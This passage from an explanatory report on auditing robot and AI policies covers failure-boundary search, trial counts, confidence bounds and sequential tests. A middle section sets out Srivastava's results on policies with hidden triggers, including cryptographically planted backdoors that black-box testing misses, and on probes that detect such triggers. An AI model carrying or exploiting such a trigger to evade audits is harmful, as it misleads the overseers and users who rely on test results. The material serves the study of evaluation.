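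The boundary makes sense only if the same image always gives the same result. The published equations for the Gaussian process omit the scatter term s², so a pass and a failure at one configuration contradict each other. Moss and colleagues have a version for systems with random outcomes, but it estimates F from weighted trials instead of drawing a boundary, and they remark that fixed failure regions lose their meaning for such systems. The warehouse's arm has random outcomes. One workaround is to run 20 trials at each configuration and give the model the observed failure rate, which the method accepts in place of a pass or fail. The auditor should then restore the scatter term, because a rate from 20 trials is uncertain.

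### Pairs on either side of the boundary

GenBo, a test generator for driving models, looks for points on the boundary without fitting a surrogate. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, keep the road and weather fixed and vary only the state in which the car starts, meaning its position, direction and speed. A *boundary pair* consists of two nearby states such that the model stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds from one and leaves it sooner from the other. "Nearby" means within 0.4 m, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. The search runs as follows:

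1. Take a state from a recording of an autopilot driving along the middle of the lane, and add a slightly harder neighbour. If the model fails from either, start again.
2. Make the pair harder up to three times in a row, by moving it away from the middle, turning it away from the direction of the road or raising its speed. Keep every version, but don't simulate them yet.
3. Simulate the hardest version. If the model fails from both states, try a version in the middle of the sequence, and keep halving until one state passes and the other fails. If the model passes from both, make the pair harder still.

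This method halves the gap between passes and failures, as the warehouse did between 2 and 10 kg, but for three variables at once. Both methods work best if harder conditions lead to worse performance. Biagiola and Tonella checked this for driving and found that the car generally strayed further from the middle of the lane as the starts became harder.

They tested four versions of Dave-2, a widely studied lane-keeping network, saved at different stages of training. All four could complete two laps from a normal start, so an ordinary test would have passed them all. GenBo still found boundary pairs, even for the well-trained versions, and the pairs of better-trained models lay at significantly more difficult states. One measure of difficulty is the *radius*, which combines distance from the middle of the lane, speed and angle, each as a fraction of its maximum. A car 1 m off-centre in a 4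 m lane, at 24 of a permitted 30 km/h and turned by 10 of a permitted 20 degrees, has a radius of

√(0.5² + 0.8² + 0.5²) / √3 = 0.62

A vendor who claims that an update made a policy more robust should be able to show that this kind of radius has grown. Biagiola and Tonella also recorded the autopilot driving from the states where the models failed and added the recordings to the training data. On new tracks, the retrained models' success rate was on average up to three times as high.

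The simulator is partly random, so Biagiola and Tonella rerun each pair the search finds. Without reruns, many pairs could be due to chance. If the model fails 30% of the time from both states, no boundary separates them, but one run from each will still give opposite results 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Randomness can also cause errors in the halving step, because after one lucky pass the search moves towards harder states when the boundary lies among the easier ones.

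Reruns give each state an estimated failure probability, so the boundary must again be defined at a stated failure probability. Two states with failure rates of 10% and 60% lie on opposite sides of the 50% boundary, but both are on the failing side of the 1% boundary. Whatever level is chosen, the result covers only a set of points. To estimate what happens between them, an auditor can add the runs to a surrogate's data.

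### ROBOGATE's map of friction and mass

The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so fitting 20,000 trials takes about 8,000 times as much as fitting 999. *ROBOGATE* has 20,000 trials and eight variables, and uses a simpler method. It tests a simulated Franka Panda arm that moves objects under a scripted controller rather than a learned policy. The variables are friction, mass, off-centre weight, object size, error in the joint positions, number of obstacles, shape and placement.

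Its first stage spreads 10,000 trials evenly over the ranges of these variables with a Latin hypercube, and the arm succeeds in 33.3% of them. The method then divides each continuous variable's range into ten bins and keeps the part where 30% to 70% of trials succeeded. The second stage runs 10,000 more trials inside the narrowed ranges. All of them include at least one obstacle, and 30% combine low friction with a heavy object. The arm succeeds in 63.9% of the second-stage trials.

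That figure doesn't by itself confirm that *ROBOGATE* has found the transition zone, as the paper claims, because an average near 50% can also come from a mixture of configurations that nearly always pass and ones that nearly always fail. For example, trials with a 1 kg object might succeed half the time overall because the object always slips at low friction and never does at high friction. Looking at one variable at a time can't separate these cases. *ROBOGATE* also reports that its second stage achieved 31.1% coverage of the transition zone, less than the roughly 40% it expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

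A logistic regression (a model in which the logit of the success probability is a weighted sum of the variables) then predicts failures from all the trials. Its AUC is 0.780, which means that the model gives a randomly chosen failed trial a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. With only the first stage's 10,000 trials, the AUC is 0.754. *ROBOGATE* argues that two stages therefore beat 20,000 evenly spread trials, but it reports the same 0.754 for those, and it's unclear whether anyone ran the 20,000-trial comparison. AUC also measures only how well the model ranks trials by risk. If every predicted failure probability were half what it should be, the AUC would not change, but every boundary would be in the wrong place.

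For the boundary, *ROBOGATE* fits a smaller model with only friction u and mass m in kilograms:

logit P(success) = −1.469 + 3.691u − 0.419m − 1.400um

The last term makes friction matter less for heavier objects. The logit is 0 at 50% success, 2.197 at 90% and 4.595 at 99%. Solving for u gives the friction that each level of success requires:

u = (logit P + 1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

| Success probability | 0.1 kg object | 0.5 kg object | 1.0 kg object |
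|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| 99% | 1.72 | 2.10 | 2.83 |

The highest friction in any trial was 1.2. The equation predicts 99% success only at frictions above this tested range, and the same is true of 90% success for the two heavier objects. At a friction of 1.2, it predicts 94% success for a 0.1 kg object.

*ROBOGATE* states in its text that a 1.0 kg object needs a friction of 0.62 for 50% success, but its printed equation gives 0.82 and predicts 39% success at 0.62. Any such number is worth checking against the formula before use.

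*ROBOGATE* also gives a separate threshold for each variable. For mass, it is 0.422 kg, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.747 kg. The interval is wide even after 20,000 trials because the mass threshold depends on friction. According to the equation, 50% success is possible up to 0.12 kg at a friction of 0.43, 0.59 kg at 0.6 and 0.96 kg at 0.8. A threshold averaged over friction may not hold at any particular friction.

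Combining separate thresholds can also produce a poor rule. *ROBOGATE* suggests using the arm at friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. At the worst combination of friction and mass that this rule allows, the paper's equation predicts 33% success, but its deployment test requires 92%.

### The variables that the map leaves out

As in the wet-floor example, the friction and mass equation averages over the variables that it leaves out, here six of them, in whatever proportions the trials contained them. Suppose that at some friction and mass the arm succeeds in 80% of trials when the joint error is below 0.01 radians and in 20% when it is larger. *ROBOGATE*'s first stage spread the joint error evenly from 0 to 0.04, so a quarter of the trials had a small error, and the average success would be

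0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

This puts the configuration on the failing side of the 50% boundary. If half the trials had a small error, the average would be 50% and the boundary would run through the configuration.

Pooling the two stages makes this worse, because they sampled the other variables differently and contributed different shares of the trials in different parts of the map. The fitted curve therefore doesn't describe the mixture of conditions in either stage or in any factory. The 95% interval doesn't account for this problem either, because it comes from resampling the same pooled trials. A scripted controller on a Franka arm completed all 68 of *ROBOGATE*'s industrial tasks, which shows how much the mixture matters.

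A warehouse that wants a map of two variables can fix the others at the values found on its own conveyor or sample them from its own records, in which case the map applies to that site. It can also keep the other variables in the model and draw the boundary for the worst values it expects. The acceptable region is then smaller, but it doesn't depend on how often the worst values occur. If the model includes the other variables, the auditor can redraw the map for a new customer without new trials, as long as the new values lie within the tested ranges.

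### Which contour to draw

*ROBOGATE*, like the work of Moss and colleagues, estimates the boundary where the failure rate is 50%. A modest number of trials shows which side of that boundary a configuration is on. The warehouse needs a much stricter limit, such as a 1% failure rate.

Fitting a model around 50% success and reading off its 99% contour is risky, because the contour's position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a loose cable makes the arm drop 5% of parcels at random, whatever their friction. Success never exceeds 95%, so there is no 99% contour. A logistic regression would still produce one, because its curve always approaches 100% as friction increases. The 1.72 in the table may be the position of a contour that doesn't exist.

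The auditor therefore has to run trials near the 1% contour. Bayesian Safety Validation uses the term f̂(1 − f̂), which is 0.25 at a predicted failure probability of 50% but only 0.01 at 1%, so it steers trials away from the boundary the warehouse needs. The auditor could adapt Ngo and colleagues' rule by applying it to the logit and setting h to −4.6, the logit of 1%. To be cautious, the auditor can then label a configuration as inside only if the upper end of its range, μ + 1.96σ, is below −4.6.

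This requires many more trials. Twenty trials will all succeed 82% of the time if the failure probability is 1%, and 67% of the time if it is 2%, so twenty are too few to distinguish the two reliably.

A measured margin can reduce the number of trials needed if its scatter is well understood. In the slip example, parcels whose *average* slip is 10 mm exceed the limit about half the time, so an average slip of 10 mm marks the 50% boundary. If slip in repeated trials follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, it exceeds 10 mm in 1% of trials when the average is 7.7 mm. The auditor can therefore find the 1% boundary by estimating where the average reaches 7.7 mm, which takes far fewer trials than counting rare drops. But the calculation relies on the tail of the bell curve, and a parcel that occasionally tears instead of slipping would not follow it.

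The warehouse should fix the level before it sees the map, because otherwise it may choose whichever contour leaves the most parcels to the arm. It should also draw the 50% and 10% contours beside the 1% one. If they lie close together, performance falls off sharply, and a small error in weighing a parcel could greatly change the chance of failure. If the 1% contour falls outside the tested range, the report should state that the trials did not find it.

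## When the boundary can be recovered and when it cannot

If its trials did not reach the 1% contour, the warehouse's natural response is to run more of them. Sometimes another week of testing is enough, and sometimes no affordable number of trials would be. An auditor can expect to recover a failure boundary when:

- the records include every variable that moves the boundary (an unrecorded wet floor can hide it completely),
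- the boundary is regular, so that a few points on it show roughly where the rest lies,
- no failure region is a tiny island surrounded by passes,
- the failure probability changes sharply across the boundary,
- the number of variables is small for the budget, and
- the policy stays the same throughout the audit.

Trials can cast doubt on these conditions but can't prove them. The auditor has to argue for them from what is known about the machine and its surroundings.

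### One variable

Suppose a driver-assistance system brakes for stopped cars unless fog cuts visibility below some threshold between 0 and 200 m. Without noise, every trial below the threshold fails and every trial above it passes. The halving search that the warehouse used for parcel mass then locates the threshold to within 200/2⁸ = 0.78 m in eight trials, whereas evenly spaced trials would need about 200 for a precision of 1 m.

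If the system instead fails in 90% of trials below the threshold and 10% of trials above it, one misleading result can send the search permanently into the wrong half. Running seven trials at each of the eight stops and following the majority takes 56 trials, and all eight majorities are right about 98% of the time.

A gradual change requires far more trials. Suppose the failure probability is 50% at 100 m visibility and falls by one percentage point with each extra metre. The table shows how many trials are needed at a single visibility to distinguish its failure probability from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

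| Visibility | Failure probability | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 20% | about 20 |
| 110 m | 40% | about 190 |
| 105 m | 45% | about 780 |
| 101 m | 49% | about 19,600 |

Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The warehouse's stricter limit also requires many trials, since distinguishing a 1% failure probability from a 2% one takes about a thousand.

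Simple halving works badly when the change is gradual, because the next point it tests may fall almost exactly on the threshold. Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe (2017), in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary*, avoid this with a line search that tests three points in turn, here 50, 100 and 150 m. If the results show which side of the threshold the middle point is on, the search keeps the half that contains the threshold. If the threshold is very close to 100 m, the middle point may stay undecided, but it soon becomes clear which sides the outer two are on, and the search continues between 50 and 150 m. Either way, the range halves. The final steps still need many tests, because by then all three points are close to the threshold.

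The guarantee for this search is very cautious. For the sharp threshold above, with failure rates of 90% and 10%, it allows up to about 16,000 trials to reach 1 m with 95% confidence, compared with 56 for majority voting. Part of the difference arises because the search isn't given the threshold's sharpness in advance. Such guarantees are useful for predicting how the number of trials grows, but not for deciding how many trials to plan for in an audit.

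### Several variables

With more variables, the threshold for one depends on the others. For example, the arm's friction threshold depends on mass. Rui Castro and Robert Nowak showed in 2007 how quickly trials can locate such a boundary, and Locatelli and colleagues restate and extend their results.

Scale each of the d variables to run from 0 to 1, and let the boundary be a function g that gives the threshold of one variable for any values of the other d − 1. Two numbers then describe how hard the problem is:

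- *Smoothness*, α. If α = 1, the boundary has limited steepness, so g changes by at most λ times the change in the other variables. If α = 2, its slope also changes gradually, and a straight line that touches the boundary at one point drifts from it by at most λ times the squared distance.
- *Noise*, κ. The failure probability must move away from 50% at least as fast as |f(x) − 1/2| ≥ c × (distance from the boundary)^(κ − 1). A sudden jump has κ = 1, the steady slope in the fog table has κ = 2, and a flatter change has a higher κ.

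Castro and Nowak's method spaces lines evenly over the other variables, searches for the threshold along each line, and joins the thresholds with a smooth surface. For the arm, that means picking several masses and finding the friction threshold for each. To locate the boundary to within ε everywhere, the lines can be about ε^(1/α) apart, so the auditor needs about ε^(−(d−1)/α) of them. Each search takes about ε^(−2(κ−1)) trials. Multiplying the two and solving for ε gives the error after n trials, leaving out constants and logarithms:

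ε ≈ n^(−α / (2α(κ−1) + d − 1))

No method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

To compare adaptive trials with random ones, the theory uses the *excess error*, the extra share of outcomes that the estimated map predicts wrongly compared with a map that has the boundary in exactly the right place. When configurations are uniformly distributed and the failure probability follows the noise rule closely, the best achievable rates are:

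- trials chosen adaptively: n^(−ακ / (2α(κ−1) + d − 1))
- random trials: n^(−ακ / (α(2κ−1) + d − 1))

For a boundary of limited steepness with a sudden jump (α = κ = 1), these become n^(−1/(d−1)) and n^(−1/d). Ignoring constants again, an excess error of 10% then takes:

| Variables | Adaptive trials | Random trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 10 million | 100 million |

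In the last row, ten bins on each of eight variables make 100 million cells, and a surface through that space crosses roughly 10 million of them. Adaptive search avoids the trials that random sampling spends far from the boundary, but it still has to follow the boundary. At the speed of *ROBOGATE*'s simulator, 10 million trials would take about six months and 100 million about five years. *ROBOGATE* ran 20,000 trials over its eight variables, enough to visit at most one in 5,000 of the 100 million cells.

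Choosing trials adaptively helps less when the pass rate changes gradually across the boundary. For α = 1 and κ = 2, halving the excess error with two variables takes 2.8 times as many adaptive trials, or 4 times as many random ones. With eight variables, it takes 23 times as many adaptive trials, or 32 times as many random ones.

Smoothness can help much more. If α = 2 and the failure probability jumps at the boundary, locating an eight-variable boundary to within 10% takes about 3,200 line searches instead of 10 million. But this requires the boundary to be smooth everywhere. A gripper that can't open beyond 40 cm puts a step in the boundary, and a smooth surface fitted across that step will be wrong on both sides of it.

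Castro and Nowak's method requires the values of α and κ in advance, and an auditor never knows them. Locatelli and colleagues remove this requirement by running the search repeatedly with increasing guesses for α. Each run labels only the configurations that are clearly to one side of its estimated boundary. Later runs can label the remaining configurations but never change an existing label, so a guess that is too high can cause errors only in the narrow band that earlier runs left unlabeled. The method still needs a value for λ. An auditor who sets it too low will miss sharp bends between the lines, and no result on the lines will reveal the error.

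An auditor can also save trials by assuming that the variables interact only in pairs. Eight variables make 28 pairs, and with ten bins per variable that leaves 2,800 cells to fill instead of 100 million. The auditor would then miss a failure that occurs only when a parcel is heavy, glossy and badly lit.

### Boundaries that are not a single surface

The method above assumes that each line crosses the boundary once. Real failures may form several separate patches. Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S²*, describe a search that can handle this. It runs on a grid of configurations, as follows:

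1. Test configurations at random until there is at least one pass and one failure.
2. Among all pairs of a pass and a failure, find the two with the shortest path between them on the grid, and test the middle of that path.
3. Repeat step 2. When a pass and a failure turn out to be neighbours, the boundary runs between them, so remove that link from the grid.
4. When no path connects a pass to a failure any more, return to random testing.

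Once the search has found one piece of the boundary, the next is usually only a few steps away, so it follows the edge. On a 15 × 15 grid with one rough-edged patch, it tested all 68 boundary points in an average of 89 trials. A method that fixed its trials in advance had to test 192 of the grid's 225 points to do the same.

That test had no noise. Dasarathy and colleagues handle noise by repeating each trial and taking the majority result. By their formula, keeping the added chance of an error on this grid to 2.5% requires about 29 repeats per point if the rarer outcome occurs 10% of the time, and about 1,800 if it occurs 45% of the time. The auditor also has to assume that no point passes exactly 50% of the time.

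### Isolated failures

The auditor has to start with random trials because bisection needs a known failure. If one island holds 0.1% of the sampled probability and the policy always fails there, finding the first failure takes 1,000 random trials on average. About 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of at least one failure, and about 4,600 give a 99% chance. If the policy fails only half the time inside the island, all three numbers double.

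Finding every patch takes more random trials than finding one. Dasarathy and colleagues' formula gives about 51 trials for a 95% chance of hitting every patch if each covers at least 10% of the grid, but about 9,900 if some may cover as little as 0.1%.

Choosing trials adaptively doesn't help find an island of failures if nearby results give no sign of it. Suppose the driver-assistance system switches from one detector to another at a visibility of 120 m, and fails only between 120 and 121 m. A pass at 100 m, or even at 119 m, doesn't show whether the system will pass at 120 m. The auditor has to test about every metre, which takes some 200 trials, compared with eight for an ordinary threshold. After the first failure, the auditor can find both edges of the band quickly by repeatedly halving the interval.

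Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the *star number*, the largest number of configurations such that any one of them could break the expected pattern while the rest follow it. For one threshold the star number is 2, because only the nearest point on each side can change its outcome alone. For a failure band covering at least a fraction w of the range, it is about 2/w, or about 400 for a band at least 1 m wide in a 200 m range. If the band can be arbitrarily narrow, the star number is infinite.

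Without noise, the worst-case number of trials grows at least in proportion to the smaller of the star number and 1/ε, where ε is the share of configurations the auditor is willing to mislabel. An auditor who can accept errors on 1% of configurations can therefore ignore islands of failure smaller than that. This may be reasonable if the failures only dent boxes, but not if they injure people.

Even a boundary with a simple shape can be recovered only if the failure region is reasonably large. For example, a straight boundary in two variables has an infinite star number, because the line might cut off only a tiny corner of the space.

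A measured margin can sometimes reveal the island, for example if the car stops closer and closer to the obstacle as visibility approaches 120 m. But if the second detector briefly returns nothing, the margin shows no trend, and the search has as little information to guide it as AutoODD had with scattered gaps.

### A policy that changes during the audit

All of these methods combine early and late results, which is valid only if the policy doesn't change during testing. Suppose a system needs at least 90 m of visibility in fog, and the auditor tests it at 100, 50, 75 and 87.5 m. It passes the first trial and fails the other three, so the threshold must lie between 87.5 and 100 m. The vendor then installs an update that raises the threshold to 130 m. The next four trials fall within the remaining range, so the system fails them all. The search then places the threshold between 99.2 and 100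 m, about 30 m too low, and the auditor wrongly approves the system for visibility between 100 and 130 m.

Nothing in the final answer looks wrong. The best clue to the error is the run of failures close to the upper end of the range. Repeating the first trial would reveal the error, because 100 m now fails. An auditor should record the software version with every trial and finish by rerunning a few of the earliest ones. Reruns also help detect slow physical changes, such as wear on gripper pads.

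### Srivastava's lower bounds

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an audit can be if a policy misbehaves only under a hidden trigger. The trigger occurs in a share ε of test cases and at least a share δ of cases in use, and it raises the average loss, which can be the failure rate, by L.

One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow and sell to someone who drives only in a snowy region. Suppose 0.1% of the test drives and all of the owner's trips are in snow. One car never fails, and another fails on 40% of snowy trips and no others. There is a 90% chance that a hundred random test drives include no snow, in which case both cars pass every drive. Any estimate of the owner's failure rate based on those results will be off by at least 20 percentage points for one of the cars.

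Srivastava's bound puts this into a formula. After m random tests, the expected error for the worse of the two cars is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

whatever method the auditor uses to make the estimate. In the example this is 9 percentage points after 100 test drives, 3.7 after 1,000 and 0.5 after 3,000.

This limit applies to an auditor who takes test conditions as they come. An auditor who can choose them, and who has snow on the list of operating variables, can drive in snow. Ten snowy trips would expose the bad car 99% of the time. The example therefore shows that an auditor can miss a fault by sampling from the wrong operating distribution or leaving out a variable, not that black-box testing is unable to find it.

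Srivastava uses a different construction for auditors who choose each test based on earlier results. A random rule scatters the trigger over the configurations so that no result gives a clue about another. However the auditor chooses the tests, each one has probability ε of hitting the trigger, so m tests find it with probability at most mε. The worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). With ε = 0.1%, L = 40% and 100 tests, this is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because a scattered trigger is on average as rare in use as in testing. The result matters when one rare failure could kill somebody, but it does not mean that an active search could miss a high failure rate on the road. He also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could plant a secret trigger that is active in every real use but that practical black-box testing would miss.

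These are worst-case results about models that Srivastava constructed, and he states that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Ordinary robot policies are likely to be easier to test, because the effects of friction and weight change gradually and a network usually treats similar images in similar ways, so most failures have other failures nearby. But nobody can guarantee this for a particular policy, so an auditor would have to rule out the worst-case behavior before claiming certainty from black-box trials alone.

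### Whether auditors need to see inside

Giving the auditor more information could help find islands that trials alone can miss. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for two kinds of access. *White-box* access covers a model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), its gradients (which show how small changes in the input would change the output) and the ability to retrain it. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

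They mainly argue that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures. They add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Their examples mostly concern language models and other software, but both arguments apply to robots too.

In the warehouse, gradients would show in one calculation how a small change to each pixel would alter the arm's next movement. Without gradients, the auditor would have to make those changes one at a time. Gradients would not show whether the altered movement drops the parcel. Activations might show that the network responds to a shrink-wrapped parcel much as it does to an empty conveyor.

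Outside-the-box information may be more useful still, and the vendor can provide much of it without handing over the weights. If the training data contain no shrink-wrap, the warehouse knows to test shrink-wrapped items next. In the fog example, the auditor would see from the code that the system changes detectors at 120 m, and could run a few trials around that point instead of 200 over the whole range. For vendors who worry about theft, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters.

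*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe by a practising auditor of algorithms, strongly disagrees. It argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the engineers who fix it to find out why. An auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest, such as an incentive to report only problems that are easy to fix. The post also rejects the claim that black-box auditors must guess at inputs, because the writer uses all available historical data and looks at how the system treated actual people. It holds that a system's internal reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

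This is persuasive for a recorded failure. If the arm drops a parcel, no analysis of its weights can show that it didn't. It is also a fair answer where a system has already made many recorded decisions about the people it will go on to affect. But a newly installed robot has no such history, and logs from other sites may have gaps. Whether it "consistently passes" then depends on which tests the auditor thought of, as Casper and colleagues argued, and their argument is stronger for a claim about a whole region.

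*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access gives direct evidence about the particular system regardless of its internals, and it leaves open when an auditor needs more. It also says that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for a robot, which may behave differently in a simulator or on a dry floor than it does in deployment.

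Regulators often have to judge a system by its behaviour alone. Casper and colleagues themselves report that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access. A regulator who knows that such an audit is insufficient still has to decide what to do when the developer refuses to provide more access. Their other recommendation, that every audit report state what access the auditor had, is easier to follow.

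Internal evidence also needs checking against behaviour. One example is the output of a *probe*, a small program that uses the activations to detect whether a hidden trigger is active. Srivastava measures a probe's quality by γ, the share of triggered cases it flags plus the share of ordinary cases it correctly leaves unflagged, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both has γ = 0.8, and a useless one has γ = 0. His method for estimating the failure rate in use assumes that the auditor already knows both shares. Measuring them requires cases where someone has independently established whether the trigger was active.

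The method also needs samples from actual use. To estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, its formula requires about 62,000 samples from use and as many from testing, even with the good probe. This is probably too few, because the proof counts every test sample towards the failure rate under the trigger, although only triggered cases help to estimate it. An auditor who could run the policy under 740 randomly chosen conditions from actual use and count the failures would get the same precision without any probe.

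A probe is more useful for deciding where to test. If it flags shrink-wrapped parcels, the warehouse can test the arm on forty of them and see whether it drops any. Detectors that monitor a policy's internal features during operation need similar checks, since a detector that has never been run on a real failure may miss one.

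## Bounding the failure rate inside the claimed region

Search results, a fitted boundary or a probe can all suggest a region where the arm works, and any of them can be wrong. Suppose the warehouse has settled on a simple candidate: the arm will handle every parcel except heavy plastic. To find out how often it fails on the rest, the auditor fixes that region and runs new trials inside it:

1. Write down the region, the definition of failure, the software version, the target failure rate and the number of trials.
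2. Pick parcels at random from the warehouse's normal traffic, and set aside any that fall outside the region.
3. Run each parcel once and count every result, including awkward ones such as a trial in which the camera froze.
4. Calculate the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results.

The trials have to be new because the old ones helped to choose the region. Suppose the arm drops 10% of parcels of every kind, and the auditor tries 100 kinds ten times each and keeps the kinds that it never dropped. About 35 kinds will pass every trial by luck, giving 350 clean trials. If the auditor treated these as a fair sample, they would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.9%, but it is still 10%, and 300 fresh trials would include about 30 drops. If the fresh trials expose a weakness and the auditor redraws the region to exclude it, those trials have also helped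 to choose the region, so the new region needs another fresh set.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose n independent trials all pass. If the average failure rate in the region were u, the chance of this would be (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 300 clean trials the bound is 0.994%, and 299 are just enough to support a failure rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. The 95% describes the procedure, in that an arm that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a drop.

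If the arm drops k parcels in n trials, the exact binomial bound is the u that solves

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n.

| Drops | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

A good arm often fails the shortest test, which allows no drops in 299 trials. In the invented figures used earlier, the arm's true failure rate on everything but heavy plastic is 0.23%, and it would still drop at least one of 299 parcels about half the time. It would have an 89% chance of passing a test that allows up to three drops in 773 trials. A bad arm has the same 5% chance of passing either test.

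### The bound covers an average

Random trials bound only the average failure probability in the region, not f(x) at each x. Suppose the arm always drops shrink-wrapped parcels of one particular size, which make up 0.5% of the traffic in the region. A sample of 300 random parcels has a 22% chance of including none of them. The auditor may then report a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct because the average is about 0.7%. But the arm would drop every parcel from a customer who ships only that kind.

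If the average failure probability is at most u, then parcels with a failure probability above t make up at most u/t of the traffic, since a larger share would push the average above u. With u = 1%, at most 2% of parcels can have a failure probability above 50%.

To bound the failure rate for each kind of parcel, the auditor needs separate trials of each kind. For the twelve combinations of material and lighting mentioned earlier, the auditor can split the 5% error allowance equally, so that all twelve bounds hold together with 95% confidence. Each combination then needs 546 trials without a failure, or 6,552 in total. Each bound still applies only to the average failure rate over whatever varies within that combination.

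### Dependent trials and early stopping

The formula multiplies the pass probabilities of n trials, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose low sun shines into the camera on one day in ten, and on those days the arm drops everything. If the auditor runs all 300 trials in one day, there is a 90% chance that they all pass, which would give a bound of 1% when the true failure rate is 10%. If the auditor runs 30 trials a day for ten days, there is still a 35% chance that they all pass. Trials on the same day share the same light, so in this extreme case the auditor has only ten independent observations, and ten passes give a bound of 26%. Running more trials per day would not tighten that bound, but testing on more days would.

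Stopping when the results look good also invalidates the bound. Suppose the auditor plans for 299 clean trials, sees one drop and extends the test to 473 trials. Each row of the table is valid by itself, but an arm with a 1% failure rate now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the test to 628 trials after a second drop raises it further.

An auditor who wants to look at the results as they arrive can use a *sequential test*, which allows for repeated looks. One simple version tracks the probability of the results if the failure rate is 0.1%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each drop multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the ratio has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The auditor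 can therefore stop when the ratio reaches 20 and claim a rate below 1%. That takes 332 clean trials instead of 299, or 587 trials with one drop instead of 473, which seems a reasonable trade for being able to stop at any time.

### Sequential comparisons of robot policies

Robotics researchers have developed sequential tests mainly to decide which of two policies is better, as a warehouse must when a vendor offers an update. Without such a test, checking repeatedly as results come in can produce too many false differences. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) checked simulated results this way using Barnard's test, a standard comparison of two success rates after a fixed number of trials. It found false differences more often than its 5% limit allows.

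Their own method, STEP, requires the evaluator to choose a maximum number of trials, N. It limits the chance of having wrongly declared a winner after n trials to 5% × n/N. Before the first trial, a computer works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each n.

| Task | Success rates compared | Trials of each before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 19 (maximum 50) |
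| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 8 (maximum 50) |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |
| Stacking cubes, in simulation | 0% and 3% | 225 (maximum 500, with a 1% error limit) |

The spill test compared one policy on familiar and unfamiliar objects, and the others compared two policies. Large differences show up quickly, but detecting small ones takes far more trials than most robotics papers report. In another carrot test, the same policy succeeded 59% of the time in one mix of scenes and 68% in another, and 100 trials of each were again too few to decide whether the rates differed. An ordinary two-sided test would need about 450 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

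STEP assumes that each trial starts from an independently drawn situation. In the towel trials, Snyder and colleagues repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so the result is convincing for those five but less so for other arrangements.

Toyota Research Institute used a test of this kind in one of the most careful recent evaluations, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. In simulation, it generally ran 200 for each combination. The operators did not know which policy they were testing. They ran every policy, in random order, from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement, and they restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. A warehouse could use all of these methods cheaply.

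The trial counts suit a comparison better than a safety bound. The team made the tasks hard enough for success rates of around 50%, where differences are easiest to see. Fifty trials without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 5.8%, and 200 would show that it is below 1.5%. A second group of people rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials, and the two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. That disagreement hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 70%, but it is more than twice the failure rate that the warehouse wants to bound, so someone should check the recording of every trial counted as free of failure.

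Comparing many policies requires still more trials. Three policies make three pairs and ten make 45, and the usual correction divides the error allowance equally among the pairs. *AnyRank* (2026) notes that this greatly weakens each comparison, and instead moves the allowance between comparisons as the test proceeds. Sequential testing can also save simulator time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applied several sequential methods to Toyota's recorded results and found they would have saved 25% to 35% of 2,000 simulated evaluations.

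### Oversampling failures and weighting them back

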